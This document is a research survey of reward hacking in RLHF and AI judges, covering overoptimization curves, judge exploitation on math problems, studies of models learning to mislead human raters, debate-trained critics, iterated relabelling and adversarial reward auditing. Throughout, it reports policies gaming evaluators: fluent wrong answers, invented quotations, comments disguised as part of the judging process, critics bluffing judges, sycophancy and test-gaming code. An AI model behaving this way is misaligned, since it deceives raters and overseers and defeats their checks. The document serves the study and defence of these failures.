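Mild optimization helps because it removes the plainly wrong answers. After that, further optimization can only exploit the evaluator's slight preference for convincing errors over correct answers. The approval rate keeps rising while the share of correct answers falls below where it started. The evaluator never changes, and it would still be right 82% of the time on the original answers.

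Now suppose raters get a critic that lowers their approval rate for convincing errors from 95% to 85%. The critic misses one in every hundred of these errors, and raters still approve those 95% of the time. On the original answers, the evaluator's accuracy rises by only one percentage point. At β = 0.02, however, the policy is correct 83% of the time instead of 8%. With still stronger optimization, the policy produces more of the rare errors that the critic misses, and the share of correct answers falls to 40% at β = 0.01 and to less than 1% at β = 0.005.

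Training can also lead the policy to kinds of answers that the evaluator has hardly seen. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that superficial features can dominate the scores of such answers. They also point out that a score discards most of what distinguishes two answers, so a valid proof and an invented argument may receive the same score. The reward then does not favor the proof, and the invented argument may be easier to write.

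### Overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality rises and falls during optimization. Collecting enough human comparisons to do this at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

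Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold score followed two formulas:

best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

In the best-of-n formula, a is how fast quality improves at first, and b is how quickly further optimization erodes that improvement. Gao and colleagues chose this formula based on results with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails for very small d, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

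The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, a − 2bd, is zero, which is at d = a / (2b). The gain there is a² / (4b). The following table compares an evaluator with b = 0.10 to a better one with b = 0.08, with a = 1 for both.

| d | Gain with b = 0.10 | Gain with b = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 2.50 (peak) | 3.00 |
| 6.25 | 2.34 | 3.125 (peak) |
| 10 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 12.5 | −3.125 | 0 |

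The better evaluator moves the peak in quality from d = 5 to d = 6.25 and raises it from 2.5 to 3.125. Cutting b by a fifth moves the peak 25% further out and makes it 25% higher, whatever the values of a and b. Quality still declines after the peak and returns to its starting level at d = 12.5. At d = 2, the gain is only 5% larger with the better evaluator, so an experiment that stops after light optimization could miss most of the benefit of a lower b.

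These values of a and b are illustrative. Reaching d = 5 with best-of-n would take about 200 billion samples per prompt, and 60,000 samples reach only d = 3.2. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), so its location is more sensitive to b than in best-of-n. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79. The values for the two methods aren't comparable, because reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence to achieve the same improvement.

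### What changed the curves

Larger reward models had a smaller b with both methods, and b changed smoothly enough with size to predict the peak for other sizes. For reinforcement learning, the value of a hardly depended on reward model size, so larger reward models mainly reduced the later losses.

More labels also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, though a and b changed less regularly than with reward model size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training for four passes on the same labels did no better than training for one, but one pass on four times as many labels did substantially better. There was also weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs are equally robust, whether that loss came from model size or more data.

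Gao and colleagues did not vary label accuracy. The gold model always marked the answer it scored higher as the better one, so every label was correct by the experiment's standard. If cleaner labels act like additional data, as they do when errors are random, they should also delay and reduce the decline. The experiment is less informative about biases that raters share, because more labels of the same kind would not remove them.

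Random errors in the scores also can't explain the decline. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, true quality would rise less than the score, but it would never fall as the score rose. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model would keep rewarding length after it had stopped helping.

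Neither a larger policy nor a KL penalty changed this result much. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started better, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. A KL penalty in reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping early. It did not raise the gold score at a given divergence, although this may depend on training settings.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO when GPT-4-judged win rates replace the gold score. Correcting for length changed the results at a given divergence but did not reduce overoptimization, and may have made it worse. A policy can still exploit an evaluator's other biases after one known bias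 is removed.

The gold model only approximates human raters' judgments. Gao and colleagues note that raters sometimes choose an answer that just appears to do what they want, and that the experiments leave out this second source of overoptimization. They also caution against extrapolating the curves to models that can deliberately manipulate an evaluator, which the models they tested could not do.

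### Better judges on school mathematics

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested how reliable off-the-shelf AI judges remain when they supply the reward directly, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with known answers. The two policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems after fine-tuning on worked solutions. Wang matched these policies with eight judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, forming 12 policy-judge pairs.

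The judge received the problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer. It classified the final answer as correct or incorrect without reasoning first, and its calibrated confidence in "Yes" was the policy's reward. Each policy trained for 150 to 250 steps with no KL penalty and no changes to the judge. To measure false approvals, Wang set each pair's threshold so that the judge initially accepted 80% of correct solutions, then tracked the share of wrong solutions that scored above it.

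The table shows the results for the smaller policy. Judge quality is the probability that the judge initially scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one.

| Judge | Judge quality | Wrong solutions accepted at the start | Wrong solutions accepted in steps 101–150 | Held-out accuracy at step 150 (33% at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
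| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.76 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 33% |

The share of held-out solutions that the judge accepted rose in all 11 pairs for which Wang recorded it. But average held-out accuracy did not rise by more than 0.04 in any of the 12 pairs, even at its peak, and with the weaker judges it eventually collapsed. In these experiments the evaluator's errors dominated almost from the start, and there was no clear initial improvement like the one Gao and colleagues saw.

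Better judges limited the rise in false approvals. Across the 12 pairs, judge quality had a rank correlation of −0.69 with this rise, measured as a share of the largest possible rise. Within each model family, false approvals also rose less with the larger judge. But even the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge went from accepting 16% of the smaller policy's wrong solutions to 47%, and from 22% to 54% for the larger policy. The 54% figure is slightly too high because the scoring program misread some correct answers; correcting for this would lower it to about 50%.

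The judges' parameters stayed fixed, so retesting them on the original solutions would have shown no loss of accuracy. A developer can detect the loss only by checking the judge against reference labels on solutions from later in training. A judge's initial quality also doesn't fully predict how much accuracy it will lose. The larger Llama and OLMo judges started with similar quality and false approval rates, but the OLMo judge ended up accepting 89% of wrong solutions and the Llama judge 76%.

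Training logs could also have been misleading. Sampled solutions became more accurate in 11 of the 12 pairs, which looks like learning. Wang checked four of these and found that the policy's samples had mostly become more consistent, with more of them giving the answer that was already most likely. In one pair, the accuracy of random samples rose by 23 points, while the accuracy of the policy's most likely answers rose by only 3.5 points, within the margin of error.

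The wrong solutions that the judges accepted mostly contained ordinary mistakes, written up fluently and confidently. The most common mistake was setting up the problem incorrectly, and the second most common was an arithmetic error. These solutions were generally no longer than the wrong ones the judges rejected, so correcting for length would not have fixed the judges' errors.

### The control with correct answers as the reward

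Accuracy might have stayed flat because the training was too short or the policies were too small to learn. To test this, Wang repeated the training with a program that rewarded only correct answers. The larger policy improved by 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so it was able to learn, and its accuracy had stayed flat because of the judges' rewards. The smaller policy improved by only 2.2 points, which may be chance, so its lack of improvement under the judges isn't evidence against them. Its collapse under the weaker judges is still evidence against those judges, because it ended at 32% when only correct answers were rewarded.

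The study covers only one task, one prompt and one training recipe, with two to four runs per pair. The 95% interval for the correlation is wide, from −0.94 to −0.14, and should be wider still because the pairs share judges and policies. The study is a single-author preprint from October 2026, and the author discloses that an AI model performed all the computations and wrote the manuscript under his direction.

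All the judges were much weaker than current frontier models, and the policies were weaker still. In a planned comparison, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger advantage over its policy than the 7-billion-parameter one, but lost its accuracy 3.5 times sooner. This suggests that a judge's quality matters more than its advantage over the policy, but 12 pairs were too few to separate the two effects statistically.

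Judges that reason first or are trained for the task might do better, but two papers that Wang cites give reasons for caution. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), policies trained with reasoning judges scored well with a stronger judge, but partly by writing answers that exploited it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that policies still exploited more accurate math verifiers, especially after the verifiers were fine-tuned. A stronger judge may therefore be harder to exploit but still unsafe to optimize against indefinitely. This is consistent with a debate-training experiment in which weakening the judge sped up the exploitation.

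### People as the evaluator

A policy that exploits a reward model may write answers that a person would immediately reject. The problem is worse if those answers also get past people, because raters then can't correct the reward model, and human evaluations of the finished policy will be too favorable. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. (This is a different team from the one that trained reward models on flipped labels.)

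The experiments used two tasks with reference labels. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long text from QuALITY and argued for its choice. It was trained with PPO against either a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes or a task-specific one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. In the second task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model solved programming problems and received a reward for passing the two easiest tests. This reward stood in for human judgment because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

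People then judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from the model before or after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the text. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong judgments, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
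|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. After training with the task-specific reward model, people were wrong 58.5% of the time, so most new labels a developer collected on those answers would have been wrong.

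The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. Less effort doesn't explain it either, since readers used their full three minutes both times and the students spent slightly longer on programs written after training. Wen and colleagues found that arguments for wrong answers had become more consistent and cited more convincing evidence, some of it invented. Wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed the simple tests the students wrote.

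A control experiment replaced the flawed rewards with a reward for correct answers only. Correctness rose, and people's acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than under the flawed rewards. Most of the effect therefore seems to have come from the gap between the flawed rewards and correctness, rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### A dispute over the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that major bugs in the training may explain much of this result. Their longer account, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, identifies two problems in the question-answering task. During training, the policy received only the first 482 tokens of texts averaging about 5,000, so it usually lacked the information to answer. The reward models received none of the text,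 so they could score only whether an argument sounded right. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the original code, the policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the training with a general reward model, gave the policy and the reward model the full text, and used a policy that had a longer context window and reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose substantially along with the reward. When they cut the texts again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower, though it did not fall during training as it had in the original setup. The missing text therefore wasn't the only cause of the original pattern.

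Chandna and colleagues had limited computing resources and reran only this one of the three settings, without human evaluators. They found that about 30% of the problem descriptions in the programming task were cut short, but they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect there. They accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but dispute how strongly ordinary training produces that behavior.

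Wen and colleagues reply that many developers have to shorten texts to save computation. They say they withheld the text from the task-specific reward model on purpose, to imitate raters who can't check a long document in the time they have. But their paper mentioned neither choice and presented the training as standard practice. The critique therefore considerably weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has effects of this size.

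The rerun doesn't overturn the human measurements. People accepted more wrong answers from policies trained against evaluators that could not check the evidence, and raters may be equally unable to check it on tasks that are too difficult or time-consuming to verify. The rerun also gives some support for improving the evaluator, since accuracy was much higher when the reward model could see the text. But the policy received the full text at the same time, so we can't tell how much of that gain came from the evaluator.

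### Whether assisted raters would fare better

Wen et al. call for more research on assisting evaluators and note that few studies have tested assistance on misleading errors. Saunders et al. and McAleese et al. tested their critics on subtle planted errors, but neither study used a policy trained against raters who had the critics' help.

A critic would have to make people reject 38% of the wrong programs they now accept to bring acceptance of wrong programs back from 47.9% to its original 29.6%. For the question-answering task, the figure is 33% or 37%, depending on the reward model. The critic would also have to avoid making people reject more correct answers.

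Some improvement is likely. The students were misled partly because they ran only a few simple tests, so a critic that ran harder ones could expose many of the remaining bugs. In the question-answering task, a tool that looked up each quotation in the text would reveal the invented ones. Both would give people evidence they can check, as did the quotations that improved fact-checking without causing over-reliance.

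A policy trained on assisted raters' labels would adapt to those raters, and flaws that the critic misses or can't explain would continue to get high rewards. When the critic reports no problems, raters might also assume the answer is sound and approve the remaining errors more readily than they would alone. Shah and colleagues suggest using further AI assistance to critique the critique, but that assistance can also miss flaws, which the policy could learn to exploit.

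The easiest test would be to give some evaluators a critic and have them judge answers from the policies that Wen and colleagues trained. This could show whether critics help people catch errors that mislead them when they work unaided. The test would probably overstate the benefit for RLHF, because those policies were never trained against the critic.

McAleese and colleagues thought the ideal comparison would be between policies trained with assisted and unaided labels, but considered it too expensive. A fuller test would extend that comparison by checking both policies' answers against reference labels at several points in training and measuring how many wrong answers each group of raters accepted. If assisted raters accepted fewer at first but eventually as many as the unaided group, the critic would only have delayed the problem. None of the experiments described here included either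 test.

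## Training a critic alongside the policy and updating the evaluator

A policy trained against a fixed evaluator can keep finding flawed answers that the evaluator scores too highly. Developers can instead train a critic alongside the policy and reward it for exposing new kinds of convincing errors as the policy starts to write them. They can also collect new labels on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model on them.

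Training a critic this way is a form of debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 as a method for training models. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was an early attempt. It used questions about stories that the judge could read only through quotations the debaters chose to reveal. Debaters can help such a judge by showing it text it hasn't seen. In preference labelling, the judge usually sees the prompt and the whole answer, so a critic has to help it check what it can already see.

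### When a critique helps an AI judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on competitive programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model wrote a solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the baseline, the solver also argued for its own solution. In the debates, a second copy of the strong model acted as critic and argued that the solution was right or wrong, whichever it believed.

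The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores on correct and incorrect solutions. A judge that approves everything scores poorly on this measure. The last two columns come from a review of the judge's correct verdicts and show how often it had checked the solution for itself.

| Solver and critic / judge | Task | Gain from the critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
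|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points (7.3 with a simpler judge prompt) | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

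In the three pairings that gained, the critic was better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge was from the solution alone. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's claims instead of checking them. Strong models were better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairings, so this advantage alone doesn't make a critic useful.

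Most of the gain came from fewer wrong approvals, which fell by 7 to 10 points in the three successful pairings while wrong rejections stayed about the same. Wrong approvals are the errors that a policy learns to exploit. The whole benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Judges who also read a round of rebuttals reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time, so a developer who only needs labels can skip the rebuttals.

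Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and because the two conditions failed together, the experiment can't show whether both are necessary. Elasky and colleagues also did not train any model on the verdicts, so the critic had no incentive to mislead the judge. In the successful pairings, the judge ended up about as accurate as the critic, which is a good result if the critic is honest, but the experiment did not test a critic rewarded for winning.

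### Training the solver and the critic together

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained such a critic at Google DeepMind. The tasks were competition-style math problems with known answers, which the researchers used to measure results but not to train the debaters. One round of training worked as follows:

1. The policy, a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, reasons privately about a problem and then writes a solution.
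2. The same policy, with a different prompt, reads the solution and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward is the rest. If six of eight votes approve the solution, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Either role can also lose reward for breaking the format, and the critic for exceeding its word limit.
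5. Reinforcement learning updates the policy's parameters from its work in both roles. The judge never changes.

The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, which simulates a future where an older model supervises the training of a stronger one.

Without the critic, accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A policy rewarded only for correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap. That share is imprecise because the 77.3% comes from a single run. It would have been 37% if that run had peaked one point higher, and 57% if it had peaked one point lower. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that training with the critic (debate)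 has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several solutions to the same problem as independent.

The steadier accuracy matters more in practice than the two-point gain. Developers need an answer key to find the peak, and they don't have one for the tasks where they need AI judges, so they would probably train past the peak without noticing.

To track the judge's own reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

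MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN count the correct solutions that the judge approves and rejects, and FP and TN count the wrong ones it approves and rejects. The coefficient is 1 when the verdicts are perfect and 0 when they are unrelated to correctness. It fell steadily without the critic and stayed stable for much longer with the critic. Without the critic, the solver also learned to insert comments made to look like part of the judging process, and nearly all its solutions contained them by 60% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With the critic, the solver did not learn to insert such comments, though it still skipped steps.

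Debate training is slower and more complicated than training against the judge alone. The researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver.

### Critics that exploit the judge

The critic earns its reward when the judge rejects a solution, whether or not the solution is wrong. Suppose the judge approves a correct solution with seven of eight votes if the critic concedes, and with five of eight if the critic raises a misleading objection. The misleading objection increases the critic's reward from 0.125 to 0.375.

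In preliminary runs without word limits, the critic learned to write much longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. If the critic always wins, the solver gets zero reward for every solution, so it can't learn which solutions are better. Kenton and colleagues conclude that with current models and methods, debate training will probably lead to exploiting the judge by default unless developers restrict the players.

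Word limits prevented this takeover but did not remove the incentive behind it. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions. The critic often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded and behaved the same way as a critic told to argue against every solution. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of problems. With a 150-word limit, it became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, although the solver's accuracy remained stable.

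A short limit also prevents the critic from explaining a subtle error properly. The right limit probably depends on the judge and the task, so a developer would have to find it by experiment. Without an answer key, the developer could easily notice a critic that wins every debate but would have trouble noticing one that misleads the judge on a tenth of the solutions.

The problem was worse with a weaker judge. When the judge could not reason before answering and had to respond in fewer than 50 words, the critic relied mostly on bluffs, including invented quotations, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply to the critique helped, making solver accuracy with the weakened judge almost the same as with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, a reply gave no advantage in preliminary tests, and each reply requires more computation.

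Training a critic to argue for the truth is difficult even when the correct answers are known. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for correct classifications, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The critic could recognize more errors than it could persuade the judge to accept, possibly because the judge was too noisy or rarely changed its verdict. Elasky and colleagues similarly found that a good critic is not enough if the judge doesn't use its claims well.

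When Kenton and colleagues had a judge compare two solutions without a critic, the policy exploited the judge faster than when the judge saw a single solution, because the judge's choices depended on things other than correctness. All their results come from problems with one correct final answer. On a subjective task, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound objection from one that is merely persuasive.

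### Better solutions from a misled judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a solver and a critic on math problems in a similar way. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

These two results are compatible because reinforcement learning depends on the difference in reward between solutions to the same problem. Suppose 90 of 100 solutions are correct, and a harsh critic makes the judge reject most of the correct solutions and nearly all of the wrong ones.

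| | Correct solutions approved | Wrong solutions approved | Difference | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 95% | 80% | 15 points | 87.5% | 0.18 |
| Harsh critic | 30% | 5% | 25 points | 36.5% | 0.17 |

The judge's accuracy collapses, but correct solutions have a larger advantage over wrong ones, so training pushes the solver more strongly toward correct ones. A developer who cares only about the solver might accept this. But the verdicts would be useless as labels, and the advantage could disappear if the critic became even more persuasive.

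Kenton and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ mainly in how much the models had left to learn. The solver used by Wells and colleagues could solve most of its problems before training, and the team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, which Kenton and colleagues think was meant to leave room for improvement. Critiques in that study could also run to several hundred words, well above the limits in the Google DeepMind runs. The judge's strength matters too, since the critic in those runs began bluffing when the researchers weakened the judge. The critic spoke last in both the Wells study and the main Google DeepMind runs, so speaking last can't explain the difference by itself. No experiment has varied these features one at a time.

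### Whether the critic needs training

A prompted critic that never changes would be much simpler to use. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, compared fixed and optimized critics in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*. They used best-of-n sampling in place of training:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions to a problem and 50 critiques of each.
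2. A weaker judge reads each solution with one critique and gives the probability that the solution is correct.
3. For each solution, the procedure favors the critiques that lower this probability most. This stands in for training the critic.
4. It then favors the solutions that keep the highest probability. This stands in for training the solver.

Suppose a judge gives a correct solution a 60% chance of being correct with any of three critiques. It gives a wrong solution 90%, 90% and 10%, because only the third critique identifies the bug. If the critique is chosen at random, the wrong solution scores higher on average, 63% to 60%. Choosing the strongest critique, the one that lowers a solution's score most, puts the correct solution ahead, 60% to 10%. But if a misleading critique could lower the correct solution's score to 5%, the same rule would put the wrong solution ahead.

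On programming problems and formal proofs, selecting solutions with the judge alone lowered their accuracy, and adding a critic counteracted this. Optimizing the critic made almost no further difference on average. Optimizing it helped on five of ten programming problems, because the stronger critiques included an input on which the program failed. On another problem, even the strongest critiques included no such input, and optimization reduced accuracy.

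Arcadia Alignment describes the result on critic optimization as inconclusive. The main experiments covered only 28 problems, and generating the solutions, critiques and replies cost about $500 per problem. The judge answered with a single word. The critics could not reason privately before writing, so some critiques raised several false objections before reaching a real flaw, which may have made the judge suspicious.

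Kenton and colleagues report the opposite. In their preliminary experiments, fixed critics did no better than no critic, which led them to conclude that the critic has to train with the solver. One likely reason for the disagreement is the amount of optimization. Choosing the best of 10 solutions corresponds to a KL divergence of only log 10 − 9/10, or 1.4, and choosing the best of 20 to about 2.0. A fixed critic may work well with this little optimization but fail with more, as fixed judges did in longer training runs.

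Best-of-n also treats each problem separately and can select only solutions that the starting model already writes. In reinforcement learning, a trick that fools the judge on one problem can spread to all of them. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth, skill at persuading the judge still carried over to new problems better than skill at solving them. A direct test would run the same long training twice, once with a fixed critic and once with a critic trained alongside the policy, starting both critics from the same model.

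### Relabelling the policy's latest answers

Developers who train a separate reward model can update it with new labels. Iterated RLHF repeats the whole cycle, each time with labels on the current policy's answers. If the policy has learned to write answers that the old reward model overrates, the new reward model's training data will include those answers.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this cycle with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled answers to 1,000 prompts in place of human raters. Overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round, and the policy's true reward rose. Most methods gained little after the third round, and all still showed a small amount of overoptimization after the fourth.

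Two design choices made a large difference:

- **Which labels to keep.** Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size. The pooled data also grows to four times its original size, so part of the advantage may come simply from having more labels.
- **Where to restart the policy.** Going back to the model from before reinforcement learning was reliable, but it discards what the policy has learned. Continuing from the latest policy, or from a mixture of the two, often failed to undo early overoptimization.

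Updating the reward model with human labels is expensive because every round needs new labels and training has to wait for them. Keeping all the old labels also makes each new reward model slower to train. Over four rounds, the reward models process ten batches of labels (1 + 2 + 3 + 4), instead of the four they would process if each used only the new labels.

The simulated raters in this experiment were always right by definition. New labels can correct errors that the reward model added, such as rewarding length when raters don't value it, but not the raters' own errors, such as those people made when they misjudged convincing wrong answers in the experiments by Wen and colleagues. On tasks where raters make such errors, each round also needs better raters, for example people helped by a critic. Wolf and colleagues did not test this.

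### Searching for exploits before training

Relabelling starts only after the policy has found a weakness in the evaluator. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* calls for developers to keep improving their judges through adversarial training (deliberately searching for a judge's weaknesses and correcting them), updated prompts and rubrics, or combinations of several judges.

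In the first of two stages in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a model called the hacker trains to get high scores from a fixed reward model. A small network called the auditor learns to tell the hacker's exploits from good answers, and the hacker loses reward when the auditor detects an exploit. The auditor takes the reward model's internal activations as input instead of the answer's text, because the activations contain information that the final score discards.

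A high-scoring answer from the hacker may be good, so the researchers need a way to choose examples of exploits. For each prompt, they compare the hacker's answer with a preferred and a rejected answer from the preference data and compute

suspicion = (1 − C) × G

G is the amount by which the hacker's answer outscores the preferred one, divided by the score gap between the preferred and rejected answers. G is zero if the hacker's answer scores lower than the preferred one. C measures how closely the direction of the activation shift from the rejected answer to the hacker's matches that of the shift from the rejected answer to the preferred one. It is 1 when the directions are the same. Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the hacker's 3.5, so G is 1.5. If C is 0.2, the suspicion is 1.2. If C is 0.9, the suspicion is only 0.15, because the answer seems to be better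 in the usual way.

In the second stage, a new policy trains with the auditor's help. Its reward is

gated reward = reward model's score × (auditor's probability that the answer is genuine)^γ

In a test on high-scoring answers, the auditor gave good answers an average probability of 0.89 and exploits an average of 0.21. With γ = 2, an answer with a probability of 0.89 keeps 79% of its score, and one with 0.21 keeps 4%. The formula works only with positive scores, since multiplying a score of −2 by 0.04 would raise it to −0.08. Ordinary reward-model scores have no natural zero, so a developer has to set the scale carefully.

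The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees.

| Training | Sycophancy | Answer length (tokens) | Programs that game the tests | Programs that pass held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary PPO | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO, reward model retrained on the hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
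| PPO with the auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Retraining the reward model on the exploits reduced each problem by 64% to 85% as much as the auditor did. Much of the benefit therefore comes from finding the exploits, and a developer could get it without the auditor. The auditor added the most on code, where it reduced gaming by a further 14 points.

The method requires an extra round of reinforcement learning for the hacker, tuning of several settings, and access to the reward model's activations. It also protects best against the kinds of exploits the hacker found. When Beigi and colleagues trained the auditor on one problem and tested it on another, it transferred fairly well between sycophancy and length. Between either of these and code, it rated a good answer above an exploit only 55% to 62% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

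The auditor also stays fixed while the new policy trains. Beigi and colleagues expect it to remain reliable because it learned against a hacker trained to evade it. But the gated reward rises whenever the auditor becomes more confident that an answer is genuine, so the policy is optimizing against the auditor too. A developer could repeat the first stage as the policy changes, but would have to train another hacker each time. The auditor's examples of good answers would still come from the preference data. Beigi and colleagues check these examples against a measure of correctness for each task, and they acknowledge that the method may not catch failures caused by flaws in the preference data.
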